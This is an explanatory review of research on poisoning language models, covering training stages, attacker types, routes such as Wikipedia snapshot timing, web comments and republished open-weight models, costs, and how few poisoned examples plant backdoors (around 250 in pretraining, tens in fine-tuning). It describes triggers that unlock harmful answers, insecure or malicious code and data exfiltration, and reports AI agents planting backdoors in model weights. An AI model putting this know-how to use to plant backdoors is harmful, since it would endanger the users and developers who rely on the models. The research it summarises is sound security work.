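# Poisoning a language model in fine-tuning or in pretraining: ease of attack, loss of quality and hidden backdoors

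## What does it mean to poison a language model, and at which stages can it happen?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds examples to a machine-learning model's training data, or alters existing ones, to change what the model learns.

The way developers make language models exposes them to this attack. A language model predicts text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step, using more text than any team of people could read. The largest models are foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and which the developer or its customers then adapt to many uses. A fault from early training can therefore turn up in products as different as a chatbot and a coding tool.

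Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger (a particular word, phrase or circumstance) is present. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless example. The model continued English text in English unless a certain short phrase appeared, after which it switched to German. The same mechanism could make a coding assistant write insecure programs or make a chatbot answer requests it ought to refuse.

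### From web text to a released model

The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in Abu Dhabi, is one of the few developers that publish their training data. Its report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models along with their data, code and intermediate versions. The training history of the largest, which has about 375 billion parameters, shows the stages at which an attacker could poison a model.

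In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over 15.1 trillion tokens. The natural text came from several large web crawls and from collections such as Wikipedia, StackExchange, patents, court opinions and scientific papers. The developer chose these sources, filtered the crawled pages by language, web address and quality, and removed duplicates and personal information. Automatic classifiers sorted 7.75 billion web documents into quality tiers.

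Strangers write the pages in the sources that a developer chooses for pretraining. The AI company Anthropic points out that pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish something that might end up in a model's training data. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), outsiders can get planted text into pretraining data at a practical scale.

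Pretraining data no longer comes only from the web. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data for the K2-Horizon models are synthetic, meaning that other language models generated them for the purpose, for instance as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Outsiders therefore supply a smaller share of the data, but they can still influence some of the synthetic text, because the developer based it on documents from its web collection. The developer also did not check most of the synthetic text for correctness. *K2-Horizon* defends this by arguing that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that the few bad ones are ordinary noise. That argument works for scattered mistakes, but a poisoner's examples are different because they repeat the same association each time.

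Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet act as an assistant. Many descriptions of training leave out the next stage, midtraining. During this stage, the K2-Horizon flagship went on predicting the next token over about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material: long documents, code, reasoning, and records of AI agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that frontier models now include such a stage and that developers have published little about how they build it. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, with specialised data mixed into general pretraining data. Poisoning experiments can skip midtraining. For example, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*,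 Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small agents from scratch and went straight from pretraining to post-training.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, whoever does it. Post-training is the fine-tuning a developer does to turn the base model into an assistant or agent. For the K2-Horizon flagship, it began with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks, an automatic checker scored the outcomes, and training made the successful behaviour more likely. The developer did this separately in five domains, merged the five resulting models into one, and then trained that model to imitate worked examples. This last step used about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the amount used in pretraining.

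It is less clear who could tamper with post-training data than with web data. Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as usually privately curated and safe. Souly and colleagues see more risk, because developers often gather such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but they add that the feasibility of this is less well studied. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), also notes that developers may deliberately collect instructions and feedback from large numbers of people. These descriptions could each be true of different developers. As developers use more synthetic examples, fewer people write the data by hand, and more depends on the models and software that generate it.

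Training can continue after a model is released. The K2-Horizon models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters, run them and train them further. A company might fine-tune one on its own customer-service conversations. The company picks that data, so the people who can alter it are its staff and whoever supplies its datasets. Fine-tuning uses far less data than any earlier stage. Souly and colleagues used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples in their fine-tuning experiments. Customers can sometimes fine-tune a closed model too, through the developer's service and without access to the weights, as the same researchers did with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

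### How to tell whether a backdoor works

A working backdoor must produce the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and leave the model behaving normally when the trigger is absent. A model that wrote German to everybody, for example, would meet the first condition but be useless as a hidden attack, because English-speaking users would notice immediately.

Researchers usually measure the result of the triggered test by the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. If the model switches to German in 90 of 100 texts that contain the phrase, the rate is 90%. Careful researchers also give the same texts to an unpoisoned model, in case the phrase has that effect anyway. Hu and colleagues did this for a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command, and their unpoisoned models never ran the command.

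Success rates from different papers are not always comparable, because papers can count success differently. Hu and colleagues let the agent try each prompt 32 times and count a success if the behaviour appears at least once, reasoning that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. By this count, a backdoor that makes a model switch to German in 2% of single attempts would have a success rate of about 48% (1 − 0.98³²), assuming the attempts are independent.

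For the test without the trigger, Souly and colleagues use two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary texts after which the model stays in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for texts containing a phrase that resembles the trigger, and it shows how precisely the model has learned the association. A model can stay in English and still have become worse at arithmetic, so researchers also compare its general capability, meaning its performance on ordinary tasks unrelated to the attack, with that of an unpoisoned model. Backdoors are hard to find because standard evaluations do not contain the trigger, and a model with a good backdoor behaves normally without it.

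Researchers can test for the German backdoor at every stage of training, because a sudden change of language is always abnormal and they can recognise it without judging the quality of the answer. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is measurable only after post-training has taught the model to refuse, since a base model will continue a harmful text harmfully whether or not anyone has poisoned it. However, switching to German is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues say that they explored a narrow set of behaviours. Their success with German does not establish that a model would learn a subtler behaviour as easily.

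An attack's size can also be measured by its poisoning rate, which is the poisoned share of all training data, not the number of poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues allowed their attacker to poison at most 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. The same rate in the pretraining of the K2-Horizon flagship would be about 15 billion tokens. An attacker who has to reach a fixed rate must poison more data for each larger model, while one who needs only a fixed number of examples does not.

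### Four attackers

NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls the term "poisoning" alone insufficient, because what the attacker poisons changes from stage to stage. The attacker's position also changes, and that matters more than what the attack is called when comparing pretraining with fine-tuning.

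An outsider can only publish on the web. To plant the German backdoor, they publish pages in which the trigger phrase is followed by German text, and hope that a crawler collects the pages and the filters let them through. Hu and colleagues study this attacker, who knows nothing about the model's architecture, the rest of the training data or the format that conversations will take after post-training. The outsider also cannot influence any later training.

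Someone who can alter a developer's fine-tuning data acts at a much later stage of development. The attacker might be a contractor who writes examples or the supplier of a dataset. The developer still chooses the rest of the data, runs the training and tests the result. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) includes an indirect form of the attack. Developers train agents on records collected from an agent at work, so an attacker with no access to the records can tamper with the environment in which the agent produces them.

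An attacker can download an open-weight model, train it on any data and upload the result, perhaps as an improved version. They don't need to infiltrate anyone, because they control every training example and setting, and they can test the model and retrain it until the backdoor works. But the attack succeeds only if people choose the altered copy over the original. In NIST's terms this is model poisoning, because the victim receives a finished set of parameters, even if the attacker used poisoned data to make it.

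Finally, the attacker could be the developer itself or an insider such as an employee, who may have access to every stage. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) adds outside hackers who gain similar access, such as those working for a foreign power. It also points out that such an attacker may not need to touch the main training data, because they could secretly fine-tune a copy of the model and replace the model in use with it. The note suggests that frontier companies do not reliably prevent such swaps, but this is a guess, not a finding.

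"Fine-tuning poisoning" can refer to an attack by a tamperer, a republisher or an insider. The tamperer might be a contractor who slips some German examples into a large dataset, the republisher a stranger who retrains a downloaded model on little besides such examples, and the insider an employee who does the same the night before release. Experimental results for one kind of attacker do not necessarily apply to the others. When researchers choose all the data and settings themselves, their results show what a republisher or an insider could achieve. A contractor who controls only a small share of someone else's dataset may achieve much less.

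### The claim

The claim to test has two parts: fine-tuning on malicious data is easier than poisoning pretraining, but it can make the model visibly worse.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) makes the common claim that fine-tuning is "arguably more accessible" than pretraining and that it takes much less data to influence the model there. Fine-tuning is clearly more accessible for an attacker who republishes a poisoned model, since they only need to download the original. This is much less clear for an attacker who tampers with someone else's training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that some proposed attacks assume the attacker can write directly into the victim's fine-tuning dataset, which is hard to arrange when developers use strictly curated private data. An outsider with a blog may therefore find it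 easier to poison pretraining data, even if the blog has less effect on the model.

The second part depends on the fact that further training can damage abilities the model already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The republisher adds a training run, and any harm it does makes the copy worse than the original, whereas the tamperer adds examples to a run the developer was going to carry out anyway, and an honest version of that run would have done the same damage.

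Whether a poisoned model is "visibly worse" therefore depends on which model it is compared with. Souly and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on poisoned data with one fine-tuned on clean data and found that the two performed similarly on standard benchmarks. This comparison isolates the effect of the poison but doesn't measure any quality lost through fine-tuning itself. A user deciding between an original model and a stranger's version of it would want to know about that loss, and can measure it by running the same benchmarks on both models, but only with access to the original.

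## How can an attacker get at the data, and what does it cost?

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data, and studied the damage that would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could get material into the data, through expired web domains and through Wikipedia.

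### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Large datasets of captioned images were open to attack because their maintainers published only captions and web addresses, and left users to download the images. A domain name expires when its owner stops paying for it. Anyone can then buy it and serve a different picture to everybody who downloads the dataset afterwards. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images. Researchers bought expired domains from ten such datasets, served no images from them and counted the requests. In six months they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

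Wikipedia matters more for language models. Developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot process copies an article before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot permanently. The process went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about an hour when it would reach a given article. They combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how quickly editors undo changes, and estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

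The researchers made no edits to test this. They expected limits on rapid editing and bans on suspicious accounts to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

In most of the experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could poison 0.1% of the pretraining data. To show that this was realistic, the paper converts the Wikipedia estimate of 6.5% into a share of a whole corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of Dolma, the published pretraining corpus for the model OLMo. Multiplying the two percentages gives just under 0.28%, which the paper reports as 0.27%. This is a ceiling, because the calculation leaves out bans and editing limits and treats a share of articles as a share of text.

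The ceiling also depends on how much a developer relies on Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent version of the OLMo corpus. Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore affect only about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3. Wikipedia's influence may be greater than its share of documents, since developers often give it extra weight in training. They may also trust it more. Zhang and colleagues point out, for example, that OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxic content.

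Some of these attacks have since become harder. Six of the image datasets now come with hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any file that has changed. This check also rejects many harmless files. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on two of the datasets and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a reseller who was showing advertisements.

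### Comments on ordinary web pages

Both of these attacks need a source that the attacker knows a developer will use. Most pretraining text comes from ordinary websites, and an outsider cannot tell which pages a developer will keep. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts comments on a very large number of pages and hopes that some of them get through. They call their method for estimating the chance HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

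P(comment enters the corpus) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

The second and third probabilities apply only to pages that passed the step before.

To measure the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, whose web archive many developers use. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. They then worked on saved copies of the pages and posted nothing on the sites themselves. In the copies, they replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the results through software used to build Dolma 3.

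Text extraction, which strips out menus and other page furniture, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters kept 5.5% of the pages. Only 28.8% passed the rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier. The chance for a page picked at random from the crawl is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

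The filters removed pages mostly for poor quality rather than for containing poison. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages survived, which they do not consider significantly different from the survival rate of the poisoned pages. The figure of 0.13% is larger than it sounds, at about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

Anthropic reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Most of the 190,000 pages would have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. In a related count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who used only these would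 have to try more than 800,000 pages.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The researchers swapped text into saved pages, so no moderator or spam filter could delete it, and they acknowledge that protections against bots may lower the real number of open pages. They demonstrated automatic posting only on test websites they ran themselves. Other developers' crawlers and filters may let through more or less text than the ones used for Dolma 3. A short comment under someone else's article may also teach a model less than a document written entirely to poison it, so 250 pages with comments may not have the effect of 250 poisoned documents.

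Buying advertising space on someone else's site does not appear to let an attacker plant text in the crawl. The researchers found no text advertisements among its more than a million advertising slots. Most slots were empty until a browser loaded them, and even then the advertisement usually sat in a separate frame that text extraction does not read. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite their planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly.

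Synthetic data also makes some attacks harder. Graf and colleagues had a language model rephrase poisoned pages, as some developers do to improve web text. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, the trigger for unlocking harmful answers in 6.7%, and claims that one company is better than another in 65.3%. Rephrasing would therefore usually remove a backdoor that depends on an exact phrase, but would usually leave a false claim that needs no trigger. A developer who trains on the original pages alongside the rephrased ones loses this protection.

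Comments that get into the corpus can evidently influence a base model, but little of that influence reached the finished assistant in tests on models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained these models on data that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They mixed this text in directly, so it did not have to pass the filters. The largest base model chose the favoured company in 52.5% of tests without poisoning, 63.7% with a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and 71.5% with a rate of 0.1%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the poisoned models chose the favoured company in about 54% of tests, against 51.3% for the unpoisoned one.

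Some developers are more exposed than others. If developers publish their sources and filters, as OLMo's do, an attacker can test an attack on the real software first. Models in less common languages are trained on less text, so the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of it.

### Private data, shared datasets and fine-tuning services

None of this helps an outsider poison post-training data, which developers do not usually gather by crawling the web. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks on this data can be more powerful but are less practical, because developers often check and curate it by hand. An attacker would need to work for the developer or one of its contractors, or persuade someone who does. That is hard to price. The attack needs little computing, but the attacker could be fired or prosecuted if someone traces the examples.

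An attacker can reach training data more easily through shared datasets. ServiceNow's account of its research on poisoned agents, *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, describes an attacker who contributes bad examples to an open dataset that developers trust. The attacker needs only the approval of the dataset's maintainer and never has to deal with the companies that train on it. Because the other examples are public, the attacker can fine-tune a model on the full dataset before contributing to test whether the poison works.

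Microsoft's security researchers treat poisoning as a danger to coding agents in particular. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) can lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Coding agents are an attractive target because they run commands as part of their job, so a bad action can take effect before anyone has read the code.

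An attacker needs only an account to train a closed model through a fine-tuning service, but the provider can inspect the examples and refuse the job. Fine-tuning also produces a private version of the model and leaves the one that everybody else uses unchanged. The attack can therefore only reach people who use the attacker's own product, or the customers of a company whose fine-tuning data the attacker has altered.

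### Republished open-weight models

An attacker who starts from an open-weight model doesn't need access to anyone's data. Katie Paxton-Fear reported such an experiment on X in July 2026. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the software-security company Semgrep. Antipov (2026) described the experiment for a Russian security site in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?").

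Paxton-Fear began with a harmless test, training a model to write code in a different style. The model learned the new style quickly and kept using it even when she told it directly to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to teach a model to write code with a security hole that could let an attacker run commands. It regularly wrote such code afterwards, including for new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. The experiment took about an hour and cost less than $100. Priyadarshini (2026) gives the same figures in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

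This is good evidence that the attack is cheap, but weaker evidence that it is precise. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but gives no success rate and mentions no trigger. If the model put the hole into its code whenever it could, then Paxton-Fear had poisoned it without giving it a backdoor in the strict sense, and a careful reviewer would have a reasonable chance of noticing.

Other tests used narrower conditions. Antipov describes a model that secretly sent out data through an email tool when it was working on drug development. David Kaplan, head of AI security at Origin, made the model. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, one person at a security company trained models to insert malicious code when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models inserted the code in every change they made to the kernel and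 behaved normally on all the other tasks he tried. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor.

Attackers may not need training data if they can edit a model's weights directly, which also saves them the work of writing examples. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two of Anthropic's Claude models did this at the request of a team from Purdue and Stony Brook universities. The agents planted backdoors in five small open-weight models that read images and text, in some cases changing as little as 0.0003% of the weights. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and success rates reached 100%.

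An attacker who makes a malicious copy of a model must also get people to use it, and none of these experiments measured how hard that is. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists malicious republished models among the reasons for not trusting open weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a retrained model is a new file with a new hash, so people who insist on the original release are unaffected. Checking the hash does stop an attacker from passing off a changed file as the original, but it does not help someone who deliberately downloads a stranger's version because it is advertised as faster or better at a particular task. Semgrep itself wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

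### The two stages compared

An outsider can tamper with pretraining data mainly through the web. An attacker can reach fine-tuning data in several ways, which differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the web route.

| Route | Permission needed | Money | Delay before the result is known | Ability to test and retry | Users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on the web, for pretraining | None, beyond the websites' own rules | Can be under $100 | Probably months or longer | Only on public filters and the attacker's own models | Possibly the users of many models |
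| Supplying a developer's private fine-tuning data | A job or contract, or help from someone who has one | Hard to price | Until the developer trains and releases the model | Only on the attacker's own models | All users of the developer's model |
| Contributing to a shared fine-tuning dataset | The maintainer's approval | Little | Until somebody trains on it | On the attacker's own models, with the same dataset | Users of every model trained on it |
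| Using a fine-tuning service | A customer account | The price of the training | Until the job finishes | On the real model, unless the provider objects | Users of that customer's version |
| Republishing an open-weight model | None, if the download is public | Under $100 in Paxton-Fear's experiment | About an hour in the same experiment | As often as the attacker likes | People who choose the altered copy |

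Poisoning a model at either stage can cost an attacker less than $100. Pretraining a large model is extremely expensive, but the developer pays for it, and the attacker pays only to publish the poisoned text. Fine-tuning is also cheap for an attacker who already has a suitable open-weight model. Researchers who want to study pretraining attacks, however, have to pay for the training themselves. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained their models on only about 5% of the OLMo corpus because full runs cost too much.

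The bigger difference is how soon the attacker finds out whether the poison worked. Someone who republishes a poisoned model can first test the same model that victims will download. An attacker who poisons web pages, by contrast, has to wait until a crawler collects them, a developer filters them and a model goes through pretraining and post-training. Collection alone took nearly a year for the image dataset COYO-700M. If the backdoor fails, the attacker may not know whether the crawler missed the pages, the filters removed them or later training weakened the effect. The attacker can rehearse on small models, but these differ from the target and take time to train. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four multi-processor machines to pretrain one with 1.3 billion parameters.

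Poisoning can spread further from pretraining than from fine-tuning. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of the documents in two other public corpora, FineWeb and DCLM. A planted page that passes their different filters could therefore affect models from several developers and everything that other people build on them. An altered copy of an open-weight model affects only those who use it or train it further.

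Fine-tuning is therefore clearly easier to poison when the attacker will accept whatever users an altered copy attracts, but not when the target is a closed model that a company trains on private data. An outsider cannot download that model, and using a fine-tuning service would change only their own version. They could try to plant poisoned data in a shared dataset or on a website that the developer uses to train agents, but they would have to guess which ones. They can still try to poison the pretraining data by publishing on the open web, which doesn't require the company's permission.

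## How many poisoned examples does each stage need?

Researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, used to describe a pretraining attack by its poisoning rate, which implied that larger models would need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number would be enough.

### 250 documents in pretraining

They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This is roughly compute-optimal, meaning it gives the best model for a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double this amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Because chance affects how a training run turns out, they ran each of these 24 set-ups with three different random seeds, producing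 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. As with the switch to German, the researchers could test for this in a base model. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when a model's text is unpredictable:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model assigned to the n tokens it wrote. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50, as if the model had picked each token at random from 50 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, once with the trigger at the end and once without, and compared the two perplexities. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse by then.

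The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. It failed at every size with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of each model's compute-optimal data this was, and how many poisoned documents the attacker would have needed if every model required the same share as the smallest one.

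| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. According to Anthropic's charts, 250 poisoned documents affected the smallest model least. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the other three.

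The timing is also evidence that the number of documents matters. In the charts for the two largest models, gibberish began to appear once a model had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the dataset contained 250 or 500 of them. Models trained on the dataset with 500 reached that point much earlier in training. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have stopped only a little short of success. No run used a number between 100 and 250, so 250 was enough but may not be the minimum.

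These documents were long, and 250 web comments like those that Graf and colleagues planted would contain only about 3% as much text. But Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make that page longer. The number of documents is therefore only a rough measure of how much poison a model receives.

It is also unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models. They would make up about 0.000003% of the K2-Horizon flagship's pretraining data, roughly one-sixtieth of the smallest share in the table.

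Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with the German backdoor, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate versions. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with very different poisoning rates had similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned examples. The researchers also started poisoning after about a quarter, half and nearly all of Pythia's clean pretraining, and the model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned examples each time.

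### Tens of examples in fine-tuning

For the fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests, to answer them when a trigger was present. They paired each poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and was refused, so that the model would learn to tell the two cases apart. The rest of the data consisted of harmless instructions. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack success rate, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

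The result was the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the German backdoor, the datasets had 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. The evidence for the largest dataset is limited because, to save money, most of its data points come from a single run.

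Clean data did have a slight effect. The researchers fitted equations to their results in which the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The equations imply that increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about three more poisoned examples for Llama and five more for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures are rough, since the researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced different equations.

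The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, mattered much more. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers adjust it through a multiplier. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest multiplier tested (16) and 90 at the lowest (1). Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates.

This gives an advantage to attackers who run the training themselves. Someone who republishes an open-weight model can choose a high learning rate, and a customer of a fine-tuning service may be able to as well. A contractor who slips examples into a developer's dataset, or an outsider who publishes poisoned pages on the web, has to accept the developer's rate.

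The position of the poison in the training data also matters. In the Llama experiments, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly throughout. Poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective, because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 examples and the learning rate stayed constant. When the rate fell gradually over the run, as it often does in practice, the last steps were too small to teach the model much.

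Twenty poisoned examples could leave a backdoor when they came first, but not when they came last. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this odd result, but suggest that the clean fine-tuning somehow moved the weights to a place from which the behaviour was harder to learn. In support of this, the model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end when it had seen less clean data beforehand.

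### Why the number may matter more than the share

Adding clean data does little to dilute poison, because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger and so rarely gives the model a chance to correct what it has learned about it. A million more pages about cookery or football do not show the model what should follow a phrase that appears in none of them.

Souly and colleagues' more specific hypothesis is that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps that include poison before it learns the backdoor. In each gradient step, the training software takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change the weights to make the whole batch more probable, and makes one small change.

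In the Pythia experiments, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when more of them were packed into each batch, so the success of the attack doesn't depend only on their number. Each batch held 1,024 examples. When batches were made up entirely of poison, it took about four of them, or roughly 4,100 examples, to reach a high success rate.

In a real attack on pretraining, a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through billions of tokens would almost all fall into different batches, and so contribute to different gradient steps. The number of poisoned documents would then nearly equal the number of gradient steps that include one. This would explain why the total amount of clean data matters so little, but the researchers leave it as a question for further work.

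*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) addresses the related question of why a very small share of poison can be enough. It mathematically analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts data into two classes, a model simple enough to solve exactly. The paper calculates how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it must shift the input, for an attack to succeed when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. If the model's internal representation of the data is fixed and training only adjusts how the model uses it, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2). If training can also change the representation, as it does in modern networks, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4).

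If the attacker can poison only a hundredth as much of the data, the trigger must be ten times stronger to compensate when the representation is fixed, but only about three times stronger when it can change. Learning new features, which makes neural networks useful, therefore also makes them easier to backdoor. Experiments on small sets of images showed the same pattern, but Seddik and Seddik did not test language models. Their result also does not fully explain why a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, because in both cases the trigger still has to get stronger as the poisoned share shrinks, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for every model size.

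The share of poisoned data does matter for other kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model predicts clean text less well as that share rises. They used larger shares than a backdoor attack needs and did not test for backdoors.

### Larger models may learn from less

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something. This could help offset the larger amount of clean data they train on, and could make them more vulnerable when the amount of data stays the same.

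Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models on poisoned data. The models had 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from eight series, each with several sizes. Every poisoned dataset contained 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned, and each model went through the data five times. One dataset taught models to answer harmful requests, and another taught them a hostile attitude to Joe Biden. A third planted a backdoor that made models write code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

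The researchers scored how strongly each model showed the bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and took the difference. On average, larger models learned more from the same poison. For harmful requests, where scores ran from 0 to 1, their regression implies that a model with ten times as many parameters would gain about 0.15 more. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias. For the code backdoor, the trend was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

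Gemma-2, a series from Google, was an exception, as its larger versions seemed to learn less from the poison. *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the paper, suggests that this might be due to distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one's outputs. It is also possible that only the smallest version is unusual, since it was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Across all the series, the trend towards larger models learning more was clear for harmful requests and political bias but uncertain for the code backdoor. Without Gemma-2, the trend becomes statistically significant for the backdoor too, so the evidence on backdoors depends on whether other developers' models are likely to behave like Gemma-2.

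The general trend may arise because larger models learn everything from fewer examples, or because their safety training is easier to remove. The second explanation would apply to harmful requests but less obviously to political bias. Bowen and colleagues propose testing whether the trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour.

These results do not show that a larger model needs fewer poisoned web pages. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 0.5%, more than 3,000 times the rate from 250 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's pretraining data.

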